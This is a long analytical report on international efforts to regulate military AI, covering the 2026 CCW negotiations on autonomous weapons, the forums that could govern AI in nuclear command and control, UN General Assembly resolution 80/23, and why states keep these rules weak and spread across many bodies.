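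The text became less demanding in 2026, when the July draft dropped the December draft's instruction that states restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians and soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The second would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning is a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the afternoon, and a weapon that has stored it as a target cannot reliably detect the change.

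The group cut the text further at its last session, from 31 August to 4 September. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). At a meeting a week later, Austria's delegate complained, without naming any country, that a few delegations had fundamentally changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, also records the chair calling the agreed elements "a monumental result".

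The final definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In den Bosch put this on record before the group adopted its report, and also explained what it means for people to choose a "specific group of targets". Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets. But the definition covers a weapon that is set to attack tanks and itself selects which objects to strike.

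All parties accepted the report on 4 September, but they interpreted it differently. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that "must" referred to obligations each state already had, and that human control did not mean constant direct control. It added that the group's work should never become a step towards binding law, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. The following week Austria called the elements a basis for treaty negotiations, while Russia saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Russia also said that each state should decide its own form of human control, which would leave little of the draft's detailed guidance in force.

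### The conference of November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a treaty and finish within a year. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year mandate, in a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published four days before the opening.

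The conference stalled on the first morning because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Without agreement on this, the parties could not adopt an agenda. Six hours later, the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia had raised the same objection two years earlier, forcing the parties' annual meeting into informal session (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

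Delegates therefore did much of the week's work behind closed doors. One draft, seen by the news agency AFP, would have opened negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and states could have added new rules later "where appropriate".

The meeting ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday with an outcome weaker than the framework protocol. The Group of Governmental Experts now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, a voluntary document or something in between.

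News reports from that week disagree about who was responsible. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. In the same report, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. The News International lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Diplomats told The Guardian, whose account Antena 3 relays in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas American delegates had looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

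Russia did most to obstruct the procedure, but the Guardian also names South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. The United States sought consensus, but not on a treaty, and Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch adviser, criticised a US proposal to take five years over a mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine. If Russia had given way, the seven proposing states would probably have obtained some kind of negotiations, but it is doubtful that they would have obtained their one-year timetable or a promise of binding law.

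China's position is less clear. The Guardian lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, yet a month earlier China had abstained on a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its policy a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. But she regretted that the procedural dispute had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing protocols, Anews reported. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the parties were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times'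 *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026).

Nakamitsu has a point, because the new mandate goes further than the old one. In 2023 the group could only assemble elements of an instrument, and now it is supposed to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. But Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining questions, and the new mandate does nothing to change that. The same states will meet under the same rule, and those that oppose binding law can object to the recommendation in 2028.

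### The arithmetic of consensus

Consensus requires only that no state object, not that every state vote in favour, but this is still hard to achieve among 128 states. If each state has a 99% chance of accepting an uncontroversial text, and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If each has a 99.9% chance, the figure rises to about 88%. Under majority voting, a majority would form about 99% of the time even if each state had only a 60% chance of accepting.

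Governments do not decide independently. Members of the European Union coordinate their positions, small states often follow a powerful ally, and few governments want to be the last holdout. If the 128 parties acted as ten blocs, each with a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, they would reach consensus about 90% of the time. The number of parties is therefore not the main obstacle.

Consensus depends much more on the least willing party than on the others. If one state has a 5% chance of accepting a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the chance of consensus cannot exceed 5%, however willing the other 127 are. Other reluctant states can stay quiet and let that one take the blame, which is what Meyer seemed to suspect in Geneva. Because they can stay quiet, nobody can be sure how many objections would remain if Russia withdrew its own.

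Delegates also rewrite the text, which the calculation treats as fixed, until the most reluctant state can accept it, so consensus tends to produce a weak document more often than none. The group was able to agree on its report in September because members removed what some of them disliked, and the conference reached a decision in November because the wording was "elaborate", which commits states to less than "negotiate". According to the Guardian, the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is true of limits on weapons themselves, but in 2003 the parties added a protocol on clearing explosives left behind after a war.

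Defenders of the consensus rule think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Russia argued in 2023 that the expert group was the right place for the subject because it included the states most active in the research. In September 2026, Britain's delegate called the CCW uniquely suited to the work because it combined legal, military and technical expertise. States that build autonomous weapons take part in the CCW partly because nobody can outvote them there, and modest limits that they accept might save more civilians than strict ones that they ignore. But this argument depends on those states eventually accepting limits, and after 12 years they have not accepted any that are binding.

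### Negotiating by majority

States that want a treaty have had large majorities in the UN General Assembly for years. The First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Russia and India voted against it. The United States voted in favour but said it would not support a process parallel to the CCW.

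In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted a further resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and ordered a meeting in New York on the subject. Officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

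A government can support a call for negotiations without intending to sign the resulting treaty. But the Assembly could convene a conference that decides by majority, or a group of willing states could organise one themselves. Groups of willing states have done this twice with conventional weapons, each time producing a treaty in little more than a year. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines without banning them. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they signed the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention in December 1997. Norway began a similar process in February 2007 on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted that treaty in May 2008.

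The United States, Russia and China, however, joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munition treaty. Several other states with large armies also stayed out, and some explained why when the First Committee voted on both treaties in 2023. Egypt complained that states had negotiated them outside the UN. It said that the mine ban paid too little attention to countries with long borders, and that negotiators had defined cluster munitions to suit what certain states produce. India said that it shared the goal of a world without anti-personnel mines but preferred the CCW's mine protocol, which allows for defensive needs. Members can also leave, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the mine ban since 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

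Supporters can reply that such treaties influence states that never join. India is outside the mine ban, but it told the committee that it had stopped making mines that detectors cannot find and had suspended exports. It attributed the first step to the CCW protocol, so the example supports both sides of the argument. A strict treaty for states willing to join it can evidently exist alongside a looser protocol for others.

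A treaty without the leading military powers could still limit the spread of autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals may obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. If a hundred governments refused to make, buy or transfer such weapons, these groups would have fewer places to get them. Those governments could do little about the weapons that Russia and the United States build for themselves.

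The group of states willing to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW might also be smaller than the groups that joined the mine and cluster munition treaties. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both treaties, but in November 2026 all four reportedly argued against binding law on autonomous weapons. Armies could accept other defences in place of landmines, but many now expect autonomy to be central to how they fight. The new CCW mandate also gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028 before joining talks elsewhere.

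## Why does no forum cover AI in nuclear command?

A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would not cover nuclear command, but governments can discuss nuclear weapons in several other forums. To set rules for AI in nuclear command, a forum would need a mandate that covers it, the participation of all nine nuclear-armed states, the power to make binding rules, and a procedure that stops any single state from blocking them. None of the eight main candidates meets all four requirements.

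Participation matters because the danger arises between rivals. India would gain little safety from restricting AI in its early warning if Pakistan did not do the same. States also tend to disregard work they took no part in. When Brazil and Norway proposed a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament in October 2025, Russia replied that it would not take part and that the group's papers would have no authority for it, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Binding force matters because a new government can drop a voluntary pledge without breaking any law.

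This is a demanding test. The nuclear arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in 2026, would have failed it because they covered only two countries. A forum that fails it can still do useful work, but it cannot make rules for all nine nuclear-armed states.

### Forums where every member can say no

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meets one of the requirements, since its protocols bind the states that ratify them. But it has no mandate to cover AI in nuclear command, it works by consensus, and North Korea has never joined.

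The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, looks far more suitable. Its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states, and its standing agenda includes the prevention of nuclear war, so it could discuss AI in nuclear command under its existing mandate. The General Assembly calls it the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum", according to the UN's account of the Assembly's votes in December 2025. The treaties it negotiates bind the states that ratify them. But its members must agree by consensus even on their annual programme of work, and they cannot start negotiating without one.

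The planned treaty on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads, shows how long one or two members can hold up negotiations. The Conference agreed on a mandate for these talks in 1995. France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, complained in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that two unnamed states had blocked the negotiations "for decades". In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 166 to 2, with 9 abstentions, to keep the subject on its own agenda, but that majority has no power over the Conference. AI would probably be harder still, because diplomats have no agreed definition of it as they do for plutonium.

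Supporters of a treaty once bypassed the Conference. When India refused to accept the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority. But adoption did not secure the consent of the states whose weapons the treaty concerned. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and the United States told the First Committee in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

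The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits nuclear weapons to the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France, known as the P5. Its parties review it about every five years and regularly discuss nuclear risk. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so these four would have to join as non-nuclear states and give up their weapons. India told the First Committee in October 2025 that there was "no question" of its doing so.

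A review conference could not bind even the P5. Its final documents are political commitments that need consensus, and amending the treaty itself requires the approval of every P5 state. The conference that ended in May 2026 failed to reach consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) confirms, so any wording on AI in its drafts is not an agreed position of the parties. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed. In October 2026, a Japanese-led resolution recorded the latest failure and called on the nuclear-weapon states to carry out their disarmament obligations in full. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, so at least four of the P5 did not support a text that mostly restated their existing duties.

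The P5 have also met on their own since 2009. They own well over 90% of the world's nuclear warheads and could discuss AI at any meeting without an outside mandate. In January 2022 they jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But their talks produce statements that are not legally binding, any of the five can block a statement, and the other four nuclear-armed states do not take part.

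Russia has argued that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion of AI in nuclear command. No forum consists of only the nine states that have them. Setting one up would give India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea a kind of recognition that the NPT denies them, and many of the treaty's non-nuclear parties would object.

### The pledge of 2022 and what became of it

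The most detailed promise any nuclear-armed government has made on AI in nuclear command is in a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote for the 2022 NPT review conference. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They also described procedures meant to give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. That passage does not mention AI, as Su and colleagues point out, but it addresses the problem that Northland's president has at minute 14.

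American officials tried to extend the promise to other states. The first version of the Political Declaration, which they published in The Hague in February 2023, contained the same language on human control and involvement. If that language had stayed in, the 58 states that had joined the declaration by November 2024 would have endorsed a clause on nuclear command.

The United States left the clause out of the final version, which it opened for endorsement in November 2023. It had consulted its allies and concluded that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Su and colleagues do not say which allies had doubts. Most of the states that joined have no nuclear weapons and may not have wanted to vouch for systems that other governments run in secret, but this is a guess.

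The *Blueprint for Action* from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, repeated the wording almost word for word. The three governments that had written the promise, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed the document, and so did one other nuclear-armed state, Pakistan. China did not endorse it, but two months later it joined the United States in the narrower statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons.

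On 31 October 2025, nine months into President Trump's second term, France repeated the original promise on behalf of all three governments. In the same statement, France explained why they had voted against a UN resolution on human control.

The pledge has therefore survived a change of US administration. But it has never appeared in a legally binding text, and neither Russia nor China has accepted its wider wording.

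### The atomic agency, the prohibition treaty and the Security Council

A nuclear-armed state can be outvoted in some international bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board can decide by majority. Under legally binding agreements, IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material and facilities declared as peaceful stay peaceful. But the agency has no authority over weapons or the systems that control them, and in nuclear-armed states it inspects only the sites that those states have opened to it. India, for example, told the First Committee that it recognised no safeguards obligations beyond its own agreement with the agency, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The agency also falls short on participation, because North Korea left it in 1994.

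In principle, the agency's members could change its mandate. An amendment to its statute takes effect for all of them once two-thirds have accepted it. But a member that objects may withdraw, and a nuclear-armed state would probably do so rather than let foreign inspectors study how it transmits launch orders.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans its parties from having nuclear weapons, so they have no nuclear launch systems to automate. Two-thirds of the parties can amend the treaty, and no single party has a veto. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

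All nine also boycotted the treaty's first review conference, a week-long meeting in New York that ended on 4 December 2026. There, the 75 parties called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to the Associated Press report *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* in the Los Angeles Times, they warned that AI and other new technologies in command, control, communication "and early warning systems" could raise the risks. The mention of early warning is useful because a promise about "command" alone may not cover the software that first identifies a missile launch.

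The 147 countries that took part included 26 that had signed but not ratified the treaty and 46 observers. South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, who presided, saw the turnout as a sign of growing interest in the nuclear threat. The moral case for such a gathering holds whichever countries stay away, because a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that gave up these weapons long ago. Their governments want a say in how others control them.

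Supporters think the treaty can influence states outside it. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and that France had just widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the conference prompted these steps, and both concern past tests rather than current nuclear operations.

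The treaty is unlikely to bind the nine indirectly either. Customary international law can bind states that never signed a treaty, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States deny that this one contributes to it. Israel told the First Committee that the treaty did not oblige it "in any way".

The Security Council can bind states that never agreed to its decisions, and it has made general rules before. In 2004, it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The five permanent members wanted the same thing and had to change little. But a rule on AI in nuclear command would restrict their own forces, and each of them can veto it. Two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have also never had a seat on the Council.

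In the Council's September 2026 debate on AI, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposing global rules would help some major powers use monopoly to preserve their technological lead, according to CNews. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China in AI and intended to stay ahead. They were disagreeing about AI in general, and a narrow text on nuclear command might divide the two countries less. It would still need the consent of Russia, which has opposed even a non-binding text.

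### Resolution 80/23

That non-binding text came from the General Assembly, where all nine nuclear-armed states vote and none has a veto. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, was its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico began consultations in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the resolution, according to the United Nations library record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico and all five co-sponsors are parties to the prohibition treaty.

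In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Legally, this demand is a recommendation.

The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will stay under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also urges them to put these policies into practice and voluntarily tell other states how they are doing so, as far as national security allows. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means the P5, so a strict reader could exempt the other four nuclear-armed states.

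In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and asks states to develop them within the mandates of existing forums, which have the gaps in mandate, membership and procedure described above. Mexico assured delegates that it was proposing no new process and no extra spending. This presumably won votes, but it left no obvious forum for the work. The fourth paragraph put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

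The demand is broader than any earlier promise because it covers whole systems, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons or the actions that inform and execute that decision. Read literally, it would apply to software that only routes messages between two bunkers. It does not specify what a person would have to do to control that software. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said that it neglected the particular nature of human control in the nuclear field and was too vague about follow-up work.

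The preamble warns of shorter response times, automation bias, intrusion and "hallucinations", the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. It also notes the promises four of the P5 had already made. It credits the 2022 wording to France and the United Kingdom alone, although the United States had helped write it and still supported it.

The First Committee approved the draft resolution on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons, were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India abstained. China and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution, but the UN's account lists only the opponents, so it does not show whether either country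 voted in favour.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States explained their position by saying that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI and that they remained committed to the human control they had promised in 2022. The complaint about benefits has some basis, because the preamble mentions ways in which AI could help disarmament, such as verification, but does not mention better warning of an attack. The US command responsible for nuclear forces already relies on AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that the technology was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say that AI plays any part in launch decisions.

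Yet this complaint alone cannot explain a vote against. Japan and India also wanted the text to give more credit to the benefits, and they abstained. Australia did too, but voted in favour because it thought the resolution would send a useful "demand signal" to the nuclear powers.

Indian analysts Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat offer another explanation in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026). They argue that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might limit their strategy. The votes on individual paragraphs fit this explanation. In the Assembly, seven states opposed the paragraph on AI's technical flaws, while eight opposed simply putting the subject on the next year's agenda, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The three Western powers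 had already promised much of what the Assembly demanded, but they seem to have been unwilling to let it ask every year how they were keeping that promise.

The United States went further than its two allies. According to Bjertén and Varella's *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (2025), US diplomats told the First Committee that settling AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". On nuclear disarmament, the United States said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the obstacle was China and Russia's refusal to engage in serious arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It also asked sponsors to bring their annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years.

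Russia's explanation raised different issues. Its delegate thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from strategic stability, the wider military balance that gives neither side a reason to strike first. He also called the resolution premature, saying that states had not agreed on what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings.

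Russia is right that states lack agreed definitions. India also said that they lacked a common understanding of the concepts involved. But governments usually arrive at shared definitions by negotiating, and Russia also voted against the resolution that set up the Geneva exchange on military AI, where they could have begun that work. If governments must agree on every term before they make any commitment, they may wait a very long time, and their armed forces will keep buying software in the meantime.

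Israel and North Korea do not appear in Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on this text. India explained its abstention by saying that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that AI might also improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

Some supporters thought the text too weak. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because they considered the risks already real. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which then "elected to turn their back". Earlier in the session, Mozambique had told the committee that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*.

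Mexico's concessions still helped. On the day the Assembly adopted 80/23, it also adopted a resolution supporting the prohibition treaty, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. The two resolutions received almost the same number of votes in favour, but five times as many states voted against the treaty resolution. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted against the treaty resolution in committee but abstained on Mexico's. Many allies of the nuclear powers are evidently reluctant to reject a demand for human control of nuclear weapons.

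The Assembly's agenda allowed states to consider a second resolution in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether they voted on one. South Korea's announcement in November 2026 doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence that no vote took place, because the announcement also omits resolution 80/23.

### How the forums compare

Three of the eight forums each meet three requirements but fail a different fourth one. A single objection can block the Conference on Disarmament, the General Assembly cannot bind anyone, and the prohibition treaty has no nuclear-armed members.

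Fixing one of these faults would tend to create another. If the Conference on Disarmament voted by majority, nuclear-armed states could refuse to attend. Giving the General Assembly binding powers would mean amending the UN Charter, which requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. The nine nuclear-armed states could join the prohibition treaty only by agreeing to disarm, and once disarmed they would have no nuclear command in which to use AI.

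In the table, "yes" means that a forum meets the requirement.

| Forum | Mandate reaches nuclear command | All nine take part | Can bind | One state cannot block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | No; conventional weapons only | No; North Korea is outside | Yes, states that ratify a protocol | No; consensus |
| Conference on Disarmament | Yes | Yes | Yes, states that ratify its treaties | No; consensus |
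| NPT review process | Yes | No; only the P5 | No; political documents | No; consensus |
| P5 talks | Yes, if the five choose | No; five of the nine | No; joint statements | No; all five must agree |
| IAEA | No; peaceful uses only | No; North Korea left | Yes, through safeguards agreements | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Yes; bans the weapons themselves | No; none of the nine | Yes, its parties | Yes |
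| General Assembly | Yes | Yes | No; recommendations | Yes |
| Security Council | Yes | No; never all nine at once | Yes, all UN members | No; five states have a veto |

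## Why do states keep the arrangement fragmented?

The weakness of the rules and the number of forums need separate explanations, because governments could have put military AI in a single forum and still agreed on very little. A race for military advantage, for example, gives states a good reason to avoid strict rules, but it doesn't explain why there are so many forums, since states could avoid strict rules just as easily in one.

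### What governments say and how they vote

The **United States** gave its reasons at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Part of his argument was that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). The day before, Trump had said of AI in the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He also said the warnings about AI came from the people who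 had warned about global warming (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

American votes since 2025 match these speeches, but in 2024 the United States voted for the first UN resolution on military AI. That resolution was no more binding than the one it rejected a year later, after a change of president. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, the United States also agreed to a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). It seems to object mainly to forums in which many other countries could shape rules for American AI.

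**China** publicly takes the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for a global system of governance based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency procedures, CNews reported. On military AI, he urged states to be cautious, avoid an arms race and always leave the final decision to humans, according to etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). Fu had already said in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, Zhang (2024) reported in *China's envoy*. In September 2025, a vice foreign minister told the Council that states urgently needed a consensus, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

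China has done less than these speeches suggest. It endorsed the first REAIM document but not the second or third, and it abstained in October 2026 when the First Committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The system Fu described would also work by consensus, so China could block any rule it disliked. A dialogue with Washington is in some tension with the principle that a few countries should not decide for the rest, though Chinese diplomats could fairly answer that exchanging views sets no rules for anyone else.

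**Russia** told the same Council meeting that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. According to Xinhua, the Russian delegate also wanted any international dialogue to rest on consensus. Two months later, Russia put its own draft on civilian AI to a vote in the Second Committee and won by a majority. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov complained afterwards that Western states had tried to delay important decisions, according to CNews. Many delegates in Geneva had grounds for the same complaint about Russia that month. Russia insists on consensus when its weapons are at stake, but it accepted a majority vote on the civilian draft, which does not cover them.

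**France and the United Kingdom** want more international rules than the United States does, at least for AI in general. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September meeting and urged states to write common rules within the UN. President Macron asked for more cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity, but said in the same speech that France would take part in the race to build the most advanced models. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Yet both countries voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and reportedly argued against binding law on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The September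 speeches were mostly about civilian AI, so they conflict with these positions mainly where Macron spoke of defence.

**India** is more consistent in that it accepts UN work on AI as long as the work does not affect its armed forces. It supported Russia's civilian draft and opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons. It abstained on nuclear command because states lacked common definitions and AI might improve command systems. **Pakistan** was among the first governments to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, and it endorsed the Seoul summit's wording on human control in nuclear command. But for years it has blocked talks on fissile material in the Conference on Disarmament, on the grounds that a halt in production would lock in India's larger stocks. In both cases, Pakistan has taken the position that would probably constrain India more than itself.

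**The non-nuclear majority** has supplied most of the votes for every UN resolution on military AI. At the General Assembly, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and called failing to regulate them an "unforgivable historical omission". But these countries want different things. South Korea sponsors the annual resolution on military AI, yet it reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and its president warned in his own speech that AI's benefits might reach countries unequally. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) observes that policy debates in developing countries have tended to focus more on AI's opportunities than its dangers. A government that fears missing out on the technology may vote for limits on its military use without working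 hard for them.

### Military advantage

The simplest explanation for the weak rules is that the leading powers expect AI to help them win wars. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for an American think tank, argues that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. Under its current five-year plan, China is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks. Governments that think this way will be slow to accept limits on what they build.

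But a race alone cannot explain why the United States and China behave so differently at the UN. China is racing too, yet it did not vote against either of the 2025 resolutions. A state's position in the race may matter more. New technologies tend to be unevenly distributed, and the states that invent them often want different rules from everyone else, according to a summary of research by the British International Studies Association. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* similarly argues that a state that expects a lasting lead has no incentive to take part in monitoring, while one that is behind may welcome it. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", and China asks for international controls.

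A lead gives a government a reason to resist rules, but the government still decides how much weight to give it. American officials also thought they were ahead in 2023 and 2024, when they launched the Political Declaration and voted for the first UN resolution. Washington and Moscow signed several nuclear treaties while each was trying to outbuild the other. The United States and China both worry about AI accidents, and steps to avoid them need not reduce either side's advantage.

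### The opacity trap

A government may also refuse limits because it misjudges how long its lead will last. Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, named this problem in the title of his 2026 article, *The Opacity Trap*. He sets out the reasoning in *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper that he revised in May 2026 and apparently developed into the article. He asks why states usually negotiate about weapons that already exist and rarely about future ones. Part of the answer is that nobody can foresee every danger, but Canfil thinks secrecy is also a cause.

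A state that is first to develop a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. The leader believes it is safely ahead and sees no reason to bargain. By the time it discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is close to use or already in service, and a ban would require both sides to give up something they have paid for.

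This misjudgement can lead a leading state to reject a ban it should accept. In an invented example, keeping the lead is worth 10 to the state, losing it and ending up in an arms race is worth −10, and a mutual ban is worth 0. If the state puts its chance of staying ahead at 80%, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from racing, so it turns down the ban. If its true chance is only 30%, racing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, which is worse than the ban. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short.

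His evidence is a formal model of how states learn about each other's progress, a new dataset of early agreements since 1850, and two case studies, on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. States restricted both kinds of weapon early, with a 1971 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed and a 1977 convention that bans the hostile use of weather modification. But neither technology ever looked decisive, so governments may have given them up mainly because they did not want them very much, and far fewer people in Washington or Beijing would say the same of AI.

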